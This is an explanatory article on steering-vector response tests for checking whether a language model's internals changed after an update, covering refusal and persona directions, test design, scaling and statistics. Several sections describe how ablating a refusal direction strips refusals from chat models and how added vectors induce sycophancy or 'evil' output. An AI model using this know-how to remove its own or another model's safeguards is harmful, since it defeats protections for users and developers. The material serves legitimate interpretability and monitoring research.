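# Steering-vector response tests as a check on whether a deployed language model's internals have changed

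## Steering directions, model updates and what "changed internals" can mean

A steering-vector response test checks whether a language model's internals have changed after an update. A tester adds a fixed direction to the numbers the model computes while processing text, or removes that direction from them, and measures how much the model's behaviour shifts. The tester repeats the test after the next update. If adding a direction that used to make the model flatter its users now has no effect, or twice the effect, that is a reason to think the model's internals have changed, even if its ordinary answers look the same.

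The more common check after an update is to run a fixed set of prompts and compare the answers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) classes this as behavioural analysis, which considers only the model's inputs and outputs. Mechanistic analysis examines the activations and parameters that produce the outputs. Behavioural analysis alone can miss internal differences because two networks can compute the same answers in different ways.

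*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually clear examples of networks that behave alike but work differently inside. The researchers trained 30 small networks to read a string of bits and report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. Every network reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then copied the values of a few internal units from a run on one string into a run on another, and checked whether the output followed the copied values. In ten networks, copying two units made the output follow more than 90% of the time. Nineteen networks needed three units, and one needed four.

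Language models can also differ internally while answering about equally well. Three models of the Qwen2.5 family name the capital of a country with at least 99.9% accuracy. In the model with 1.5 billion parameters, two attention heads (components that carry information from one position in the text to another) are enough to transfer the answer. The models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters need three. The case closest to an update is a small language model that He and colleagues examined at several points in its training. With the threshold at 95%, the number of heads it needed went from two to three and back to two. Its accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%, so comparing only its answers would have given little reason to suspect a change.

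### The residual stream and its directions

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads it, computes something, and adds the result back on. The running total is the residual stream. If x is the vector for one token at the start of a layer, the layer does two things in turn:

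x̃ = x + Attn(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The attention part, Attn, brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small network, works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Steering is possible because layers only add to the stream. A vector that a researcher inserts halfway up stays in the sum, and all later layers read it unless one of them adds its opposite.

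Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in activation space, so that the further an activation extends along a direction, the more of the concept is present. The usual way to find such a direction, called difference in means, is to average the activations on one set of texts and subtract the average on a contrasting set.

This example uses two numbers per token, although real models use thousands. Suppose the average activation is (5, 6) on harmful requests and (2, 2) on harmless ones. The difference is v = (3, 4), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing v by its length gives the unit vector r = (0.6, 0.8).

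Steering by addition replaces x with x + αv, where α is the steering coefficient. With α = 1, the harmless average (2, 2) moves to (5, 6), which is the harmful average. With α = 0.5, it moves to (3.5, 4), halfway there.

Directional ablation removes the direction instead:

x' = x − r(r·x)

r·x measures how much of x lies along r. If r is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation x is (5, 5), then r·x is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7 times r, which is (4.2, 5.6), from x leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r.

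When interpreting a test, it matters that addition shifts every activation by the same amount, while ablation removes each activation's entire component along the direction. That component is 7.8 units for the harmful average and 2.8 for the harmless one, and removing it moves both averages to the same point, (0.32, −0.24). Later layers can then no longer use the gap between the averages to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

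### Refusal as the standard case

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) made refusal the standard example. The researchers studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the differences in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions at many places in the network, and kept the vector that performed best on separate prompts. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Refusal rates dropped sharply when the researchers ablated the direction. When they added it, the models also refused harmless requests, including one for three health benefits of yoga, which a Gemma model declined because yoga could be dangerous.

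The ablation result indicates that the direction is necessary for refusal, and the addition result indicates that it is sufficient to produce refusal. Arditi and colleagues described their work as an existence proof and conceded that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal as such. The name "refusal direction" therefore describes what the vector does when someone intervenes on it.

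The experimental finding has held up better than the claim in the paper's title. He and colleagues repeated the measurement in five models with at most 7.6 billion parameters each. The unmodified models refused between 65% and 91% of 572 harmful requests. Removing one direction cut that to at most 1.4%, and adding one made the models refuse 94.5% to 99.8% of harmless requests.

Later work disputes that a single direction fully accounts for refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several directions that control refusal independently of each other, and cones (regions spanned by several directions) in which every direction controls it. They also showed that two directions at right angles can still interfere with each other under intervention, so geometry alone cannot establish that they act independently.

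In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, from refusing hate speech to refusing questions too incomplete to answer. The cosine similarity between these directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them had almost the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and benign, and the choice of direction mostly changed how it refused. Ablation was more selective. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities.

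These findings are compatible if the 2024 result is taken to show that a sufficient direction exists, not that it is the only one. Two vectors that produce equal responses may therefore be different vectors, and a test panel that contains only the safety direction could easily miss a change in how the model refuses requests it is unable to carry out.

### How a persona vector is built

Refusal is convenient because a response either refuses or does not. Character traits such as sycophancy (agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right) come in degrees, and researchers use persona vectors for them. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, on training chat models, credits the method to Chen and colleagues (2025). Later studies use it with small variations.

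The recipe starts from a trait's name and a short description. A language model writes pairs of instructions, one that draws the trait out and one that suppresses it. The model under study then answers the same questions under both instructions. A judge, which is another language model, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that fail to show what the instruction called for. For each remaining answer they average the residual stream over all the tokens of the answer at one layer. The persona vector is the difference in means between the two groups:

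v = (mean over answers that show the trait) − (mean over answers that do not)

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) used 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction, which gave 100 answers per trait before filtering. A persona vector comes from text the model has written, whereas Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from the point just before the model begins to answer.

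Steering with a persona vector is again addition, but Moskvoretskii and colleagues changed the formula in a way that helps when comparing versions:

h' = h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the activation, ‖v‖ is the length of v, and μ is the average length of the activations at that layer in the model being steered. The coefficient c then gives the size of the push as a fraction of a typical activation's length. Without such a correction, adding a vector of length 5 is a much larger change to a model whose activations have length 7 than to one whose activations have length 70. Activation lengths varied substantially across the checkpoints in their study.

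The recipe does not always work. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied it to 53 traits in two open-weight models. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write any "evil" answers, so there were no positive examples to average. A vector from a fine-tuned variant still steered the original model, so the original already had the direction even though the extraction had failed. In addition, all nine task-related traits, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, scored high without steering, and adding the vector raised the scores very little. In such cases the response is small because the score has little room to rise, so it is not evidence that the trait is absent.

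### The kinds of update

A developer may change a model in several different ways between versions. Lambert sorts the training that follows pretraining (the long initial run of next-token prediction) into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference training uses comparisons in which one response is better than another; direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular method that learns directly from such pairs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and reinforces the attempts that succeed.

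Two further kinds of update have more to do with cost. Quantisation stores the model's numbers with fewer bits, so that it runs faster and in less memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small add-on. If W₀ is a weight matrix with m rows and n columns, the updated matrix is

W = W₀ + s·BA

where s is a scaling constant, B has m rows and only k columns, and A has k rows and n columns. With m = n = 4,096 and k = 16, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers in this one matrix and LoRA about 131,000.

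These updates change the weights in different ways. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) compared published models before and after each stage. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the parameters unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 6% to 15% unchanged. The reinforcement-learning updates were still full-rank, meaning they were not confined to a few directions even though they altered relatively few parameters. LoRA, by contrast, can alter every entry of a matrix, but only along k directions.

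Two fine-tuning methods can reach the same score and still produce different models. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) breaks weight matrices down into their singular vectors, the axes along which a matrix stretches its input. Full fine-tuning mostly adjusted the existing axes, while LoRA often added prominent new ones, called intruder dimensions, that bore little resemblance to any original axis. Models that were equally accurate on the new task differed in how much of the old one they had forgotten. Shrinking the intruder dimensions restored much of what had been lost, with little loss of performance on the new task.

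### Three senses of "changed"

Saying that a model's internals have changed can mean at least three things: its weights differ, it encodes the same information along a different direction, or a different mechanism now produces the behaviour. These are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

**Changed weights.** Someone with both sets of weights can compare the files to see whether they differ, and after almost any update they will. But the size of the change is a poor guide to its effects. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compared GPT-2 before and after DPO training against toxic language and found that every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found similarly small changes in the MLP weights of four models, yet average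 toxicity scores fell by between 50% and about 60%. Mistral-7B's score, for example, fell from 0.507 to 0.191.

**Changed direction.** Conversely, nearly all the weights can change while the behaviour stays the same. *QuaRot* (2024), a quantisation method, relies on a theorem about transformers, the architecture behind current language models. If one rotates the whole residual stream and adjusts the weights that read from it and write to it to cancel the rotation, the output stays exactly the same. Engineers do this because rotated activations are easier to store with few bits. *ConQuR* (2026) uses the same invariance, with one rotation shared by every layer. The outputs match exactly only before quantisation rounds the values.

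In the two-number example, let the rotation be a quarter turn, which sends (a, b) to (−b, a). The activation (5, 5) becomes (−5, 5), and the unit vector r = (0.6, 0.8) becomes (−0.8, 0.6). The activation still contains 7 units of "harmful", now along the turned vector, and the model uses them as before. A tester who applies a frozen vector, meaning the old r carried over unchanged, finds only 0.6 × (−5) + 0.8 × 5 = 1 unit to remove, and the ablation leaves all 7 units of "harmful" in place. A re-extracted vector, computed afresh on the new version by the same recipe, would point along the turned direction, and ablating it would remove all 7 units. The response to a frozen vector can therefore collapse even when the model computes the same function in the same way.

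Training may move some of a model's directions and leave others alone, rather than rotate them all together. Du, Li and Cai (2025) found in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that the truthfulness direction stays much the same between a base model and its post-trained version, while the refusal direction differs and carries over only to a limited degree.

**Changed mechanism.** This means that the behaviour now depends on different components, or on the same components arranged differently. It is usually what people want to know after an update, and it is the hardest of the three to establish. For example, in the toxicity case, researchers agreed that the weights had moved little but still had to revise their account of what the training had done. The earlier explanation was that DPO works by dampening a small number of "toxic" neurons. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving those neurons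 their post-DPO activations inside the model from before DPO, and recovered only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts spread across all the MLP neurons, roughly half of which pushed away from toxicity and half towards it, with a net reduction.

Whether DPO changed the mechanism depends on how finely one describes it. The vectors that promote toxic words are still in the model, almost untouched, but the output now depends on a new balance among thousands of neurons. A similar choice arises in He and colleagues' study of five language models that differ only in the random seed of their training. If a set of attention heads must carry the answer 90% of the time, all five models need two heads, but at 95% some need three. Whether those models share a mechanism depends on the threshold, so a tester who wants to report a changed mechanism has to fix the threshold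 before looking at the new version.

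## How a steering-response test is built and scored

A tester should settle the threshold, the vectors, the prompts, the steering strength and the scoring method before looking at the new version, because choosing any of them after seeing results can make a change appear or disappear. The tester first chooses an earlier version as the reference, then fixes every part of the measurement, estimates how noisy it is, runs it on both versions, and finally compares the results.

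### The reference version and the panel

The reference version is the earlier model on which the tester calibrates the rest of the test. Keeping the same reference version for several releases helps the tester catch small changes that add up, provided its weights stay available. If the tester instead compared each release only with the one before it, five updates that each moved the response by 0.05 in the same direction would all pass a test with a threshold of 0.10, even though the last version would be 0.25 away from the first.

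The panel is the fixed set of vectors, layers, coefficients, prompts and scoring rules that makes up one test. The tester should check each vector before including it. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction behind capitulation, in which a model drops a correct answer because the user objects. They accepted a direction only if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and it beat directions fitted to shuffled labels. AUROC is the chance that the direction ranks a random capitulating exchange above a random steadfast one, so guessing would score 0.5. The direction in Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.778, and ablating it cut the rate of switching to a wrong answer by 4.8 percentage points, or about a quarter. The direction in Llama-3.1-8B barely passed at 0.710, and ablating it had no detectable effect. The tester should therefore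 measure each vector's response on the reference version as well as its separation, because a vector that has no effect there cannot reveal a later loss of effect.

The test prompts must differ from the prompts that produced the vector, and they should use more than one phrasing. Aamir and Bin Adil wrote five wordings for each of four kinds of objection and assigned them to questions by a fixed rule, so that every model received the same wording for the same question. In Llama-3.2-1B, an effect from their earlier work, which had used a single wording per kind, did not replicate.

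The scoring method can also change the result, even for a behavior as simple as refusal. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, scored 3,000 answers with both a language-model judge and a list of typical refusal phrases. The two methods agreed on 92.4% of answers, but the judge counted 58.6% as refusals and the phrase list 63.1%, mostly because the list also counted answers that opened with a warning and then complied. A tester who switched scorers between versions could therefore see a shift of 4.5 points with no change in the model. A false shift could also appear if the judge's provider updated it without notice.

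The score also has to cover the same set of items each time. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, studied whether a model follows a passage in the prompt when it contradicts the model's memory. Their original score divided the number of answers that followed the passage by the number that followed either the passage or memory. Steering produced more answers that did neither, and the score left these out. When they fixed the list of items beforehand and counted every one, one estimated effect went from −0.040 to −0.162.

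### The noise floor

The noise floor is how much the response varies when the tester measures the same version repeatedly. Even if the model always picks its most probable next token, the number format used in the calculations can change its answer. Aamir and Bin Adil found that labels produced with two 16-bit formats matched those from 32-bit calculations 88.4% and 89.6% of the time.

Many such changes cancel out in an average. Suppose 20 of 200 labels flip, each with an equal chance of going either way. The net change is typically about √20, or 4.5 prompts, which shifts the refusal rate by 0.022. A response is the difference between two rates, so its typical error is about 0.032. That is large enough to matter, so a tester should run both versions at the same precision. The exception is when the update is itself a quantisation, because the loss of precision is then part of the change being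 tested.

The software used to run the model can also affect the result. Aamir and Bin Adil found that two programs running the same model disagreed often enough to distort a small effect, and that only one of them made Llama-3.1-8B fall into repetition loops. They therefore ran the ablated and unablated models in the same program. They also checked a new set-up by repeating an old measurement. The result, 0.422, fell within the earlier interval of 0.362 to 0.473. The equivalent for a version test is to rerun the reference version whenever the software changes.

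Refusal rates also vary between training runs. When Glass and colleagues repeated one training run five times from the same starting model, the rates were between 0.13 and 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.011. A tester needs to account for this variation before attributing a difference between releases to the training recipe, but not when checking only whether the releases differ, because the variation is a real difference between models.

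### Arms and responses

An arm is one condition under which a version answers the prompts. Each version needs an unsteered arm, a steered arm and a random-vector arm. For a version M and a vector v, the response is

R(M, v) = score of M with the intervention − score of M without it

and the quantity of interest is the difference between versions:

D = R(new, v) − R(old, v)

The steered and unsteered scores in a response come from the same model version and the same prompts. This guards against the common mistake of comparing only the steered scores. For example, if steering raises the old version's sycophancy score from 20 to 60 and the new version's from 35 to 75, the steered scores differ by 15 points, but both responses are 40. The update would have made the model more sycophantic without changing how much the vector raises its score.

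The random-vector arm shows how much effect any push of the same size would have. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) illustrates why it is needed. Syed fine-tuned four models on insecure code and found a direction in each that, when subtracted, reduced the spillover of code into answers by 21 to 51 points. Directions translated from one model family to another also worked, with reductions of up to 46 points, but random directions worked about as well. Without the random-vector arm, the directions would have seemed to transfer between models.

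When the steering vector is added to the model's activations, the random vector should have the same length as the steering vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also built control vectors from the real answers with the trait labels shuffled, which tests whether any split of the same data would steer the model.

Ablation needs a different control. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, a random direction accounts for an average of 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so ablating it removes almost nothing and a null result is guaranteed. A fairer control is to ablate a random direction that accounts for about as much of the activations' squared length as the direction being tested. Another is to ablate a direction that failed validation, as Aamir and Bin Adil did with one from Qwen2.5-1.5B, and check that behaviour does not change.

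The test takes a moderate amount of computation. A panel of 12 vectors at one coefficient needs 25 arms (one unsteered, 12 steered and 12 random-vector). With 200 prompts per arm, that makes 5,000 answers per model version.

### What addition and ablation each test

Adding a vector tests what the later layers do with it. If adding a sycophancy vector makes answers more sycophantic, the vector is sufficient to produce the behaviour at that layer and on those prompts, but the model may not normally produce sycophancy that way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, points out that an inserted vector may bypass the earlier computation that would normally produce it. The test could therefore miss an update that changed only the layers before the insertion point, for instance by altering when the model detects a chance to flatter.

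Ablation tests whether the direction is necessary for the behaviour. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) notes that a route through the model can be sufficient without being necessary if backup routes exist. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends testing for both sufficiency and necessity, since an intervention that shifts behaviour identifies one way to change it but doesn't rule out other mechanisms behind it. A panel should therefore include both steering and ablation.

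Even so, ablating one direction is not enough to establish necessity. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained probes (small classifiers that read a property from activations) on models doing tasks such as counting open brackets, then ablated the direction a probe relied on and trained a fresh probe on the remaining activations. The fresh probe recovered the original accuracy in every case Jiang checked, so the information was still in those activations.

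An ablation can leave the information it targets elsewhere in the activation. Suppose a model writes the same value y twice, so that the activation is (y, y), and the ablation removes the first entry, leaving (0, y). The behaviour collapses if later layers read the first entry and doesn't change if they read the second. Because y survives in both cases, the ablation tests only whether the model depends on the copy it removed. To remove the information itself, Jiang removed directions one at a time until no linear probe could beat chance. This reduced the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%.

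A weaker response to ablation in a version test therefore has at least two explanations. The new version may have stopped using the information, or it may now read another copy of it. *Many Are My Names* (2026) avoids ablation for this reason and instead pushes activations both ways along a direction, which still has a measurable effect when several directions carry the same content. However, steering can push activations outside their normal range, so the paper interprets the direction and consistency of an effect but not how the effect grows with the size of the push.

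### Which version the vector comes from

The tester can take a steering vector from the old version of the model or the new one, and can apply it to either version. The original measurement applied the old version's vector to the old version, and the other three combinations are also useful.

One form of the test applies a vector estimated on the old version, unchanged, to the new version. Gupta and Gupta estimated a direction for following the passage before any training, then subtracted it from the activations of versions trained later. The response shows whether the direction still affects the new version's later layers as it did the old version's.

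One form of the test extracts the vector again from the new version. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) extracted a new refusal direction at each stage of sequential fine-tuning and ablated it on 60 harmful requests not used in the extraction. This shows whether the new version has a direction that controls the behaviour, but not whether it is the same direction the old version had.

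**Steering the old version with the new version's vector** shows whether the old version could already respond to what the update produced. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a method for finding directions that distinguish a fine-tuned model from its original, uses this test to check whether a capability was present but dormant before fine-tuning.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) describes a closely related experiment. The researchers averaged a Llama-3.1-8B model's activations before and after supervised fine-tuning, using prompts with no cue towards a particular answer, and subtracted the first average from the second. They then added the difference to the original model's activations and gave it prompts that did contain a cue. The original model gave in to the cue 18% of the time without the vector and 87% or 88% of the time with it, depending on the layer. A random vector of the same expected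 length left the rate at 17% or 18%. This differs from a steering-response test because the vector captures the average effect of a whole round of training rather than a single trait. Still, the result indicates that the original model could already act on cues this way once its activations were shifted.

Moving a vector between versions requires both to have a residual stream of the same width. It makes most sense when one version descends from the other, because there is no reason to expect a model trained from scratch to represent a trait along the same direction.

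The table shows what each pattern suggests when the test adds the steering vector. "Steady" means close to the response on the reference version, and "weak" means clearly smaller. These interpretations are inferences from what each combination tests.

| Frozen vector in new version | Re-extracted vector in new version | New version's vector in old version | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
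| Steady | Steady | Steady | No detectable change for this trait at this layer |
| Weak | Steady | Weak | The direction moved, and the new version may use it as the old one did |
| Weak | Steady | Steady | The new version has stopped responding to the old direction but uses one to which the old version also responds |
| Steady | Steady | Weak | The new version responds to a direction that the old one largely ignores |
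| Steady | Weak | Weak | The extraction probably failed on the new version |
| Weak | Weak | Steady | The new version still forms a usable direction, but its later layers respond to it less |
| Weak | Weak | Weak | The behaviour no longer follows one such direction, or the direction moved and the extraction failed |
| Steady | Weak | Steady | Hard to explain by a change in the model, so recheck the scaling and the noise |

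The quarter turn of the residual stream described earlier produces the pattern "weak, steady, weak". A tester who ran only the frozen vector could not tell this turn from a real loss of the mechanism. The patterns mean much the same thing with ablation, except that a weak response shows that the behaviour depends less on the direction, which can also happen when the model has a second copy of the information.

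### Scaling the push

Transformer layers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before processing it, so the formula given earlier for persona vectors sets the push as a fraction of the steered model's average activation length. Gupta and Gupta measured an average activation length of 103.7 in a Qwen model and 26.7 in a Llama model. A push of length 20 is therefore 19% of the Qwen average but 75% of the Llama one. Pushes on the scale that suited Qwen severely damaged Llama's text.

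If an update raises the average length from 50 to 60, a coefficient of 0.2 in that formula means a push of length 10 on the old version and 12 on the new. The tester should keep the coefficient fixed. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did so across most of their pretraining checkpoints but chose new coefficients for the chat models, so response sizes are not directly comparable between the two groups.

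Scaling can also hide an internal change, because a scaled test compensates for longer activations. The tester should therefore report the average activation length for each version beside the response. Ablation needs neither scaling nor the length figures, because it removes however much of the component is present.

### Dose-response curves and coherence

Testing at a single coefficient gives one point on a curve, and what can be learned from that point depends on the curve's shape. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived the shape for a simplified language model and tested it on eleven real ones. As the coefficient grows, the probability of the target concept follows an S-curve, barely changing at first, then rising steeply and levelling off.

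An invented pair of curves shows the consequence. Suppose the trait score at coefficient c is

score = 100 / (1 + e^(−(c − m)/0.05))

where m is the coefficient that brings the score to 50. Let m be 0.30 in the old version and 0.36 in the new. At c = 0.30 the old version scores 50 and the new one 23, a gap of 27 points. At c = 0.50 they score 98 and 94. The same difference between the models looks dramatic on the slope and negligible on the plateau. Testing at several coefficients reveals that the whole curve has shifted.

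Pushing harder also damages the text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured this by cross-entropy, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. For small coefficients α, their formula for the increase has the form

increase in cross-entropy ≈ k·α²

where k depends on the model and the vector and is never negative. Doubling a small push therefore roughly quadruples the damage. At very large coefficients the vector swamps everything else, and the model's next-token probabilities no longer depend on the prompt. They depend only on the vector, the final rescaling and the weights that turn the last activation into words. A test at that strength could report a steady response even if an update had rebuilt every layer in between.

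When judges score whole answers, the scores often form a hump rather than an S-curve. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that trait scores rose at low coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also saw departures from the S-curve when strong steering made punctuation the most probable next token. The two results can be reconciled because a judge would find little of a trait such as sycophancy in an answer made up of punctuation.

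Every arm needs a coherence score. It is safer to keep every prompt in the denominator and report the share of incoherent answers separately than to discard those answers or count them as ordinary ones. Discarding them makes the set of prompts being compared depend on the steering. Counting them as ordinary answers would record gibberish as compliance, because it contains none of the phrases on the refusal list.

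Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the coefficient in two steps. The tester first finds the largest coefficient that can be used before the output degenerates, then looks below it for the strongest effect that stays within a set limit on quality loss. Such a limit can reduce the effect. Gupta and Gupta recovered at most 40% of the improvement that DPO training had produced, but at that setting the steered model's next-token probabilities were too far from the original model's. The largest push that passed all their checks recovered 35%. In a version test, the tester chooses the coefficient on the reference version and uses the same one on the new version, even if the new version would respond better to another setting.

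### Absolute and relative scores

The response as defined here is an absolute change. Some studies report a relative one. For refusal, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado use

relative drop = 1 − (refusal rate after ablation) / (refusal rate before)

which is 1 if ablation removes all refusals and 0 if it removes none. The attraction is that it corrects for the starting point. A version that refuses only 15% of harmful requests can lose at most 0.15, even if its remaining refusals depend entirely on the direction.

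The relative drop can exaggerate small changes when the baseline refusal rate is low, because it divides by that rate. In a hypothetical test with 60 prompts, one version refuses 57 requests before ablation and 60 after, and another refuses 9 before and 12 after. Each gained three refusals, so both absolute responses are +0.05, but the relative drops are −0.05 and −0.33. Three extra refusals could easily be noise, yet they look like a substantial reversal in the version that seldom refuses. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado warn of this problem, having measured a relative drop of −0.29 on a model with a baseline refusal rate of 0.15.

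Measures of how much of an intervention's effect survives have the same weakness. Glass and colleagues built steering edits permanently into models' weights, trained the models further, and calculated the share of the original effect that remained. They did not steer again after training, so this was not a steering-response test, but the same arithmetic applies to one. For one edit meant to shorten answers, the surviving share in Qwen3-14B was 0.29. The edit had shortened answers from 30.8 tokens to 17.1, and further training brought them back to 26.8. The low share reflects a change of only about ten tokens, because the model's answers were already short before the edit.

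Neither scale is right for every case. A report can give the steered and unsteered rates for both versions so that readers can calculate results on either scale.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A tester ablates the refusal direction and puts the same 200 harmful requests to both versions.

| | Refusal without ablation | Refusal with ablation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
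| Old version | 0.95 | 0.10 | −0.85 |
| New version | 0.94 | 0.30 | −0.64 |

Without ablation the versions are almost identical, and a check of ordinary answers would pass the update. The responses differ by 0.21. To judge whether that could be chance, treat the four arms as independent for now. A refusal rate p measured on n prompts has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the four variances add up:

standard error = √[(0.95×0.05 + 0.10×0.90 + 0.94×0.06 + 0.30×0.70) / 200] ≈ 0.045

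z = 0.21 / 0.045 ≈ 4.7

For a single comparison, a z above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. But testing 12 vectors gives 12 chances of a false alarm, so the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 12. This raises the threshold to about 2.87, and the result is still well above it.

With 50 prompts and the same rates, the standard error doubles to 0.09 and z falls to about 2.3, which is below the threshold. The tester would therefore not flag a version in which three times as many refusals remain after ablation.

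Treating the arms as independent wastes information, because the same prompts appear in all four. Some requests draw a refusal under almost any condition, and pairing removes that shared variation. For each prompt, score a refusal as 1 and compliance as 0, and calculate

d = (ablated − unablated, new version) − (ablated − unablated, old version)

The average of d is still 0.21, but its standard error is now the standard deviation of d divided by √n. In the simplest case, the 60 requests that the new version refuses include the 20 that the old version still refused under ablation, and little else changes. Then d is 1 for 42 prompts and 0 for the rest, so the standard error drops to 0.029 and z rises to 7.3. With 50 prompts in the same proportions, z is about 3.6, which is enough to pass.

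Real answers will be messier. If d is 1 for 55 of 200 prompts and −1 for 13, the average is again 0.21, but z is 5.5. With 50 prompts in the same proportions, z is 2.7, just short of the threshold. Pairing helps in both cases and only requires keeping a record of each prompt. Aamir and Bin Adil compared two kinds of objection in a 14-billion-parameter model and found that the overall rates of switching to a wrong answer differed by less than one percentage point. But pairing the results by question revealed a much larger difference. Among questions where only one kind of objection made the model switch, one kind was responsible about three times as often as the other.

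A model's repeated answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence. Aamir and Bin Adil, who had five exchanges per question, handled a similar problem by repeatedly resampling whole questions and recalculating the effect each time. None of these standard errors covers a fault that shifts a whole arm at once, such as a software change, so the tester still has to compare the result with the noise floor.

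Showing that a response is steady takes more data than many testers will expect. A difference may miss the significance threshold only because the test used too few prompts. Gupta and Gupta used an equivalence test, in which the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be unimportant, and then shows that the true difference is probably smaller. If the margin is 0.10, the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors must be below 0.10 to pass at the 5% level. With the unpaired standard error of 0.045, the observed difference can be at most about 0.026. With 50 prompts, 1.645 standard errors come to 0.15, so even an observed difference of zero would not show that the response was steady.

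## The case that a steady response shows a persisting mechanism

If a frozen vector passes such an equivalence test, shifting the new version's behaviour about as much as the old version's, one reading is that the mechanism behind the behaviour persisted through the update. Otherwise, the result would be a strange coincidence. A steering vector is a list of thousands of numbers, and it has an effect only if later layers respond to those particular numbers. If an update had replaced those layers' mechanisms, there would be little reason for the new ones to respond to the old direction, since two random directions in a residual stream of 4,096 numbers have a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016.

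The argument also assumes that training mostly reuses directions the model already has. Training adjusts existing weights in small steps. If a model already has a direction for flattery, training can make it flatter less by slightly changing how strongly that direction is activated, and there is no pressure to build a second one. On this view, most updates should leave the response steady, and a steady response is causal evidence, because the tester changed the activations and the behaviour changed as a result.

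### Persona vectors from the start of pretraining

The longest run of evidence comes from Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout pretraining. The team chose 17 checkpoints, ranging from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens into training, and tried to extract vectors for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. Because a model at this stage does not follow instructions, they described a character called Alex, malicious in one version and kind in the other, and had the model continue a sentence about what Alex would do in some situation.

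They first steered each checkpoint with its own vector, on 20 situations not used for extraction. Vectors that worked appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. The directions may have formed before the method could detect them, because earlier checkpoints wrote text that was too incoherent or never showed the trait. After 21 billion tokens, the unsteered model continued a sentence about Alex's business competitors with a remark about producing things nobody else could, while the model steered with the evil vector wrote that Alex killed them. The humorous vector, however, still had only a small effect at the end of pretraining.

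Random control vectors and controls built from the real answers with shuffled labels barely moved the scores. The real vectors had three to ten times the effect. For sycophancy, the controls usually lowered the score slightly, while the real vector raised it by as much as 42.5 points.

The researchers then froze the vectors and added them to the final pretrained model and to the versions after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Vectors from the first 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of pretraining, still steered the finished chat model, and vectors from later checkpoints steered it more strongly.

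The stages of post-training had different effects:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** had mixed effects. With vectors re-extracted at each stage, the response fell only for impoliteness, which fits the polite tone of the example answers. It rose for the other three traits. The frozen evil vectors also had a larger effect after this stage.
- **DPO** accounted for most of the suppression, including that of evil and sycophancy.
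- **Reinforcement learning** reduced the responses only slightly further.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the rise for evil to vectors being easier to extract from instruction-tuned models. That could explain the rise for the re-extracted vectors, but it cannot explain it for the frozen ones, which all came from pretraining. A more likely cause is that the test changed, since the chat models answered in their own chat format and the team had retuned the steering coefficient for them.

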